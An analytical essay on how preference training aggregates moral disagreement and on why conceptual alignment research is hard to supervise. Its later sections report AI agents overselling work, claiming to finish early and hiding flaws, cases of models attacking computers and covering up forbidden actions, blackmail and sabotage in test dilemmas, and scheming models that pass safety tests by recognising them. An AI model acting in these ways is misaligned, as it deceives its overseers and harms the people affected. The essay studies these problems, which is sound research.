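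Researchers can check whether a model's moral advice is consistent without knowing the right answer. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that most of the models tested leaned toward answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could flip with the wording. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I tell my colleague?" and to "Should I keep this to myself?" At least one of those answers must be bad advice, but a rater who sees only one of them can't tell. The researchers traced this bias to fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Maier, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*) that high ratings like those in Dillion's study don't make a model's advice more sound.

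### What expert graders agree on

*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning in a response rather than whether its conclusion is right. For its 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 to +3. A criterion for the layoff dilemma might be "considers what the colleague stands to lose by buying the house."

Two experts independently judged whether models' answers met these criteria. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If chance alone would make them agree half the time, they agreed on 87.5% of the judgments. That is good agreement, but the question was fairly easy, since two people can agree that an answer mentions the house and still disagree about whether the employee should speak up. To get a single set of correct labels for choosing an AI judge, *MoReBench* picked one of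 the two experts' judgments at random.

The team also asked experts to write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same on average, 0.53 and 0.55. The team wanted this result because it suggests the rubrics don't favor either side. It also means a model trained on these scores would get no direct guidance on which side to take. Something else would have to determine its advice, such as its earlier training or whichever conclusion makes it easier to meet the criteria.

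Even the standard for good moral reasoning depends heavily on how the rubric is written. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of a benchmark's human-written rubrics broke its own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points for the same answers.

Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics. Those from three frontier models covered 84–89% of the considerations in the experts' rubrics, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had met only 68–72% of the experts' criteria by weight. They conclude that the benchmark underrates models' moral reasoning. That seems partly right, but a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81%, so listing considerations may not require much judgment. Deciding how much each one matters is harder, and competent people tend to disagree about it.

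Agreement on a verdict can hide this kind of disagreement. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude matched the majority of human annotators on 94% of verdicts about deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. But when people and models chose the principles behind these verdicts, the overlap was only 0.235. The overlap is the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number either chose, so a perfect match would be 1. An employee who keeps news secret because of a promise and one who does so for fear of being fired will act differently once their manager says the news is no longer secret. Training that rewards only the verdict does not favor one reason over the other.

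### How training settles a split

An early system called MedEthEx learned medical ethics from an ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that the system needed a definite answer for every case, so it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed. This forced its developers to notice the disagreement, whereas modern preference learning combines contradictory ratings into a single ranking.

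Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which ranking it produces. A reward model usually gives each answer a score and predicts raters' choices from the difference between two scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of Y − score of X))

Suppose the employee with the secret has three options: keep quiet (A), press the manager to tell the colleague (B), or tell the colleague directly (C). Sixty percent of raters care most about keeping the secret and rank the options A, B, C. The other 40% care most about the colleague and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each option wins.

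| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keep quiet | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, press the manager | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C, tell the colleague | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

No set of scores can reproduce all of these win rates. The best fit makes each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones, so B, which has the highest total, gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that about 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

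Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds generally if raters compare every pair of options equally often. The resulting order matches the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the others. B is a defensible winner because everyone ranks it first or second, but so is A, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. Choosing between the Borda count and majority rule is an ethical decision, and a developer who fits a standard reward model makes it, perhaps without knowing it.

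Suppose the raters never see option C. A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, so the model learns to recommend keeping quiet, even though the raters and their values haven't changed. Showing C less often can have the same effect. With the same fitting method, A takes the lead once each comparison involving C is less than half as common as the comparison between A and B.

This could happen during ordinary training. C scores worst, so the model learns to stop suggesting it. If the developers then collect new ratings on the model's latest answers, C will hardly appear, and a reward model trained on those ratings will score A highest. The model's advice would switch from pressing the manager to keeping quiet, although no rater had changed their mind.

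Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of the students giving feedback have high incomes and prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users get slightly better answers, while a few may not find out how they could afford college.

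Raters who understand the system have a reason to lie. If a little over a third of the raters who put confidentiality first pretended to rank B last, B's total would fall below 1.2 and A would win.

AI judges can also settle a disagreement by siding with the majority. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares three human examiners with 26 AI judges on essays from a Thai law exam. Where the marking rules didn't specify how to assess the reasoning, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and most of the AI judges adopted the majority's. A developer who picks the AI judge that agrees best with the examiners would therefore also be picking the majority's reading. Although the study concerns law rather than ethics, trainers could easily make the same choice for a judge of moral advice.

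### Whether anything can drift without a true target

A skeptic might accept all of this and still deny that it involves Goodhart's law. If the question about the colleague and the house has no correct answer, then a proxy has no target to diverge from, and training has only changed which opinion the model gives.

The AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner accepts the premise but not the conclusion. In Steiner's view, people don't have a single set of "True Values" for an AI to find, because inferring anyone's values means choosing how to interpret what they say and do. Two observers can agree about everything a reluctant heroin addict says and does, yet one may think the addict wants heroin and the other that the addict wants to be free of it.

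Steiner therefore restates the law as a claim about how interpretations of what people value relate to one another. Reasonable interpretations mostly agree about familiar situations, but strongly optimizing for one tends to lead to unfamiliar situations, where the result may look excellent by that interpretation and terrible by the others. This is much like extremal Goodhart, with the other interpretations taking the place of the true target.

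Steiner illustrates the danger with ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a strange dish 2 out of 10, and the tenth malfunctions and rates it 1,000. The average is 101.8, so a system that picks the highest average will serve this dish instead of one that all ten rate 8. A more cautious system would give extra weight to the low ratings or mark down dishes whose ratings differ widely between models.

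Critics can reply that this shows only that true values are hard to identify, not that they don't exist. They can add that arguments from Goodhart's law usually assume a true target to show that optimization can go wrong even in the best case, so a proxy is no safer if there is no true target. This second point seems right, and it counts against the skeptic too.

A more serious problem for Steiner is deciding which interpretations are reasonable. If every interpretation counts, almost any change will be bad under at least one of them. Steiner answers that people also have views about how others should interpret them, and that an AI should learn those views too. This is circular, as Steiner accepts, but people do the same when they tell a friend what kind of advice they want.

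The simplest way to apply this idea to moral advice is to measure drift against each standard separately. Suppose two panels of raters, one that puts confidentiality first and one that puts the colleague first, score a model's advice out of 10 before and after training.

| Standard | Share of raters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality first | 60% | 6.0 | 7.5 |
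| Colleague first | 40% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Weighted average | | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Someone who watches only the average will see a slight improvement and miss the two-point fall. The fall isn't necessarily a fault, since some standards deserve to lose influence, but somebody should approve or reject it. If both panels' scores fell while the training reward rose, that would be a Goodhart effect by either panel's standard, and the developers could fix it without deciding which panel was right. Habitually answering "no" regardless of the wording is probably a fault of this kind.

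Another option is to treat raters' considered verdicts as the target and their quick ratings as the proxy. Trainers could give the raters a week, the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side, then ask them again. This fits Marcus's complaint about casual raters, and the gap can be measured by how often raters change their minds. However, the order in which they hear the arguments may affect their verdicts, and a persuasive model could influence their reflection as well as their first impression. Some raters will also still disagree after careful thought.

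Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, reply to the skeptic that disagreement doesn't rule out moral truth, just as a dispute among doctors doesn't rule out a correct diagnosis. On their view, a model can drift from the truth even while every rater approves, as it might have if slaveholders had trained it. But realists have no agreed way to measure that drift, so the existence of moral truth doesn't help them design a reward. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that calling an AI a moral expert assumes moral expertise is possible, which philosophers also dispute.

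Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind, and many think moral judgments express attitudes or commitments. But they can still consider some outcomes of training worse than others. Someone committed to keeping promises may also be committed to not being swayed by flattering prose. Training that exploits a weakness for such prose conflicts with the second commitment, whether or not moral facts exist.

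Realists and anti-realists have more reason to differ about averaging rival standards. A realist can treat the standards as competing guesses at one answer, so it may make sense to weight each by its probability of being right. An anti-realist has no such probability and has to defend the weights as a fair compromise. Neither view supports preference learning's default weights, which depend on who happened to do the rating and which answers they compared.

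### Keeping the standards apart

Trainers can avoid hiding disagreement in an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some comparisons favored helpful replies and others favored harmless ones, without telling the model which was which. The method detected that information was missing and flagged answers on which the two goals conflicted. Choosing cautiously when scores were uncertain then greatly reduced how often the reward model favored replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

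A wide range of ratings shows that raters disagree but not why. They might have different moral views, or some might have been tired. To tell these apart, trainers need to know which standard each rating reflects. *MoReBench* provides this information for 150 dilemmas, for which experts wrote each rubric strictly according to one of five moral theories.

Models averaged 65.9% under Kant's ethics of duty and 64.8% under Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. They averaged 58.0% under Aristotle's ethics of character and 56.7% under David Gauthier's theory, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. Models may be better at some theories than at others, or some rubrics may be harder to satisfy. In either case, a trainer who added up the scores would again be weighting the theories by accident.

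The model still has to give the employee one reply, so keeping separate scores only postpones the choice of how to combine them. A trainer could reward the answer with the highest minimum score across the standards. In the layoff case, that would probably favor pressing the manager, which neither group ranks last. But a group could then veto every answer it dislikes by scoring it zero, and the rule may favor advice too vague to offend anyone. *MoReBench* reports something similar in Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, whose reasoning often recommended a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. They met only 32% and 39%, respectively, of the criteria for a helpful outcome.

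Each standard is still a proxy, based on fewer ratings than the combined data would provide. Gaming two scorers at once should be harder than gaming one, unless both groups of raters share a weakness, such as a liking for confident prose. Someone also has to decide which standards to include, and any view they overlook has no influence.

Separate standards are therefore clearly better for testing a model, but less certainly better for training it. In testing, they would show whose standards a new version meets less well, and would take little extra work beyond asking raters which considerations they put first. In training, developers would need a rule for combining the standards into a reward, and the model could learn to exploit that rule, like any other, over a long run. The advantage is that developers would have to choose the rule openly, and other people could object to it.

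An adviser can often leave the final choice to the person asking. It could tell the employee that pressing the manager respects the confidence and may still protect the colleague, and that if the manager refuses, the decision depends on how much weight the employee gives to a promise. Raters from both groups might approve of that reply. But in 41% of *MoReBench*'s dilemmas, the AI itself must act. An AI agent that handles the company's personnel files and learns about the house can't just present both views, because saying nothing to the colleague is also a choice.

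## Conceptual research on AI alignment, where all four difficulties meet

Someone has to decide whether an AI agent is safe before a company lets it handle personnel files. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Much of this research is experimental work that a good programmer can check, but the conceptual part includes interpreting the results.

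Suppose a company has run ten experiments on a new model. Some gave it a chance to lie to a simulated customer, some gave it access to a password it wasn't supposed to use, and some searched its internal activity for signs of deception. The model passed all ten. A researcher has to decide whether these results show that the model is safe to release. That requires judging whether a simulated customer is enough like a real one, whether the model recognized that it was being tested, and how small the risk of disaster must be to call the model "safe".

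### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think companies could get this research badly wrong if they hand it to AI agents, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which each generation of models helps to assess the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the company releases the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

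The argument starts from alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on what counts as success. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically flawed, because asking more people won't fix the errors. For instance, most 19th-century physicists believed that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

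Bowkis and colleagues argue that interpreting the ten experiments is a task of this kind. There is presumably a fact about what the model would do if it could cause serious harm, but the company can't safely test this. For training purposes, that is about as bad as having no ground truth. Researchers have to measure stand-ins, such as honesty in a simulation, and experts disagree about how much each one proves.

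Experiments and a better theory eventually led physicists to give up the aether. An AI company that relies on experiments to correct its ideas about alignment might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous model. The feedback would then come too late to prevent the harm, which is worse than waiting six months to learn whether someone was right to quit a job.

This seems too pessimistic about current models, whose failures do provide feedback. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic investigates real incidents in which AI systems attacked other people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. But incidents mostly reveal failures that a model can't or doesn't hide. A scheming model that waits for a better opportunity would have the same clean record as a safe one. The record is also getting harder to interpret, since Claude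 Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### Errors where reviewers are least likely to look

Suppose AI agents write reports on a company's experiments, people review the reports, and the company trains the agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be mostly ones that reviewers miss.

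Suppose a batch of reports has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but 10% of the subtle ones. Training then reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors reviewers find | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |

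The number of errors found falls by 82%, but the number missed falls by only 18%. A company that sees only the errors found would think the research had become more than five times as reliable. Training has still helped a little, but it would do harm if the agents learned to turn obvious errors into subtle ones, or if the company responded to the improvement by reviewing less.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and leaves the name visible to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer is unlikely to check for it. Agents can also produce far more reports than people can read carefully. Later, their arguments may depend on concepts that no human rater can follow.

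### Ten experiments that count as three

Even if every report is correct, the researcher can combine them wrongly. Suppose the company initially estimates a 20% chance that its model is scheming. A safe model would pass every experiment, and a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the experiments are independent, a scheming model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. Ten passes therefore reduce the probability of scheming from 20% to about 0.02%.

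Now suppose that all ten experiments assume the model can't tell a test from real use, and there is a 10% chance that this is false. If it is false, a scheming model will behave well in every test, so

P(ten passes if scheming) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

The probability of scheming after ten passes is now about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than before. Another 90 experiments of the same kind would reduce it only to 2.4%. The ten experiments together provide little more evidence than three independent ones would.

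Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers rely on one theory of how models behave. They expect AI agents to make such overlaps more common, because agents often share weights and training data. Some overlaps, such as two papers using the same technique, are easy to spot, but others may be unknown. The company could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Debate between AI systems can break a claim into steps that a judge can check, but Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing versions can properly recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

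Careful reviewers may well give AI-written research less weight because they know it is unreliable, which would lead to a lot of wasted research rather than false confidence. Someone who treated the ten experiments as three would be about right. But the correct discount depends on the chance that the shared assumption is false. The final probability of scheming is about 0.3% if that chance is 1%, and about 11% if it is 50%. The researcher can't work out which figure to use from the ten results, so the answer depends heavily on a judgment made outside the experiments.

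### Philosophy without a method or feedback

Some of that judgment is philosophical. To say whether a model has a hidden objective, a researcher needs some idea of what it means for a model to have an objective. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about philosophy and AI, argues that philosophy lacks both a settled method and feedback. Mathematicians can check a proof against agreed rules and physicists can run experiments, but philosophers have argued about the nature of knowledge for more than two thousand years without agreeing on how to settle the question.

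If this is right, developers can't write down good philosophical reasoning as rules, and they can't reward a model for getting the right answer. They could reward it for persuading philosophers, but that would be training on approval again.

Some feedback is still available, though. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers accepted the counterexamples, which were far easier to check than to think of, but they still haven't agreed on what should replace the definition he refuted. Developers could similarly reward an agent for finding a false assumption behind the ten experiments. Rewarding it for correctly reporting that no such assumption remained would be much harder, because a failure to find one might only mean that nobody had thought of it.

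### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Researchers also have to choose which ideas to pursue, and Bowkis and colleagues count this among the tasks that are hard to supervise. In ordinary AI research, researchers can at least compare experts' opinions of an idea with what happens when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and the rest by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had rated the ideas without seeing any results.

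Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their preferred topics, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about them. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method. Fifty-eight experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Average rating out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
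|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The overall rating fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones. AI ideas went from clearly ahead on every measure to slightly behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance, but the difference between the two drops is much less likely to be. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger drop for AI ideas either, since reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally well.

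Before seeing results, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Some AI-generated proposals also included plans that were hard to carry out. One earned praise for a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Researchers removed human evaluations this way from six AI-generated ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six didn't change the main result.

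These ideas came from a 2024 model and covered one kind of research, so they are weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas. They are better evidence about the reviewers. Experts rating proposals in their own field preferred the AI ideas by 0.8 points, but that lead vanished when people tried the ideas. For the AI ideas, excitement ratings from before and after the trial were negatively correlated. Nobody had trained the agent on these reviewers' ratings, so the gap existed before any training that might have widened it.

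Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict which ideas will work, and perhaps using its predictions as a reward. That model would be another learned scorer, but researchers could at least test it by trying more ideas. The equivalent test for the ten safety experiments would be to release the model and see what it does.

### One researcher's experience of overselling

AI agents may also exaggerate what they have done. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they often stopped early but claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making it clear. This happened mostly on large, difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

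Greenblatt once had agents build a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, but the questions gave away the result of one step. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample and didn't mention the flaw, though it pointed it out immediately once he asked whether there were any issues. He suspects that training had rewarded work for looking complete, because graders couldn't easily tell whether it was.

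Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but persuasive write-ups sometimes misled it. Runs that cheated tended to accomplish less but look better, so the reviewer's assessment could be a poor guide to a project's real progress. Greenblatt solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another with fixes tailored to his own work. In the safety example, the ten experiments would share another weakness if the same kind of agent wrote them all up and the same kind of reviewer approved them, because the same exaggeration might mislead the reviewer all ten times.

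This is one expert's experience, and he didn't count failures under controlled conditions. Greenblatt says his use is unusual because he often leaves agents to work alone on tasks near the limit of their ability. He also can't always tell a misleading report from an honest mistake. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less. A few months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. The two views may be compatible, since Hubinger was thinking partly about what a model would value on reflection, and Greenblatt about how models behave at work.

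Later measurements support parts of Greenblatt's account. NolanSmyth and colleagues found that agents usually didn't admit to skipping files. Greenblatt also forecast a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan reported in December for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models fit that forecast, although Gray Swan's tasks differ from his. He thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking isn't much easier than doing the work. That prediction is harder to test, because someone would have to recognize the bad work to count it.

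### Whether good judgment carries over

If trainers can't reward good judgment directly, they might train models on other things and hope that judgment improves too. AI agents are already very good at the checkable side of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and sycophancy, and used public benchmarks to score the results. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

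The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed people on another alignment problem, training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. But these tasks came with a score, and Chen and colleagues distinguish their work from the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Someone still has to decide whether a better score on a deception benchmark means that a model will deceive people less when it matters. There will be more of these decisions as agents produce more experiments.

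Optimists expect training on a wide enough range of checkable tasks to improve performance on everything else. They can point out that models already write well, although no program can reliably score prose. Bowkis and colleagues reply that writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise. People recognize good writing, so training on their feedback could explain why models write well without any transfer from checkable tasks. This removes one of the optimists' better examples, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

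There is firmer evidence that good examples can influence behavior in very different situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

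A dataset about 28 times smaller, in which the AI faced no dilemma of its own, produced the same result. Users asked for advice on ethical problems, and the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model trained on this dataset also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on imitations of the dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

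In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents' benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. So what a model learns from advice or fiction can change how it acts when given tools and a goal.

However, few people dispute that blackmail is wrong, so a model needs good values to refuse it but not unusually good judgment. A model could refuse every time and still count ten overlapping experiments as independent. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards when its training encourages it. Good examples might not be enough if reviewers kept rewarding oversold research.

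Other evidence is less encouraging. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs before its later training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations like the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, the choice of documents made little difference.

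These results are consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also found that the most obvious training transferred badly. The OpenAI team used a different model and different documents, either of which might explain why its results were worse. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Transfer therefore seems possible but hard to predict from the training examples alone.

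That makes testing essential. Kutasov and colleagues could test for transfer because they knew which actions in their dilemmas were bad, so they tried many datasets and kept those that worked. A team training a model to interpret safety experiments would have no comparable score for choosing its datasets. As Bowkis and colleagues put it, directly measuring how well training carries over to a task requires being able to evaluate performance on that task.

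They suggest practicing on cases where someone knows the answer. Some research questions are hard for most people but easy for a specialist. Others have answers published after the model's training data ends. Models could also forecast events that depend on one another, which would test whether they can combine related evidence. A developer could train one copy of a model on checkable tasks and another on good advice, then give both old sets of experiments whose conclusions later proved right or wrong. If one copy was consistently better at spotting the assumption that failed, its training would have improved the kind of judgment the safety decision needs, at least on questions that people eventually answered.
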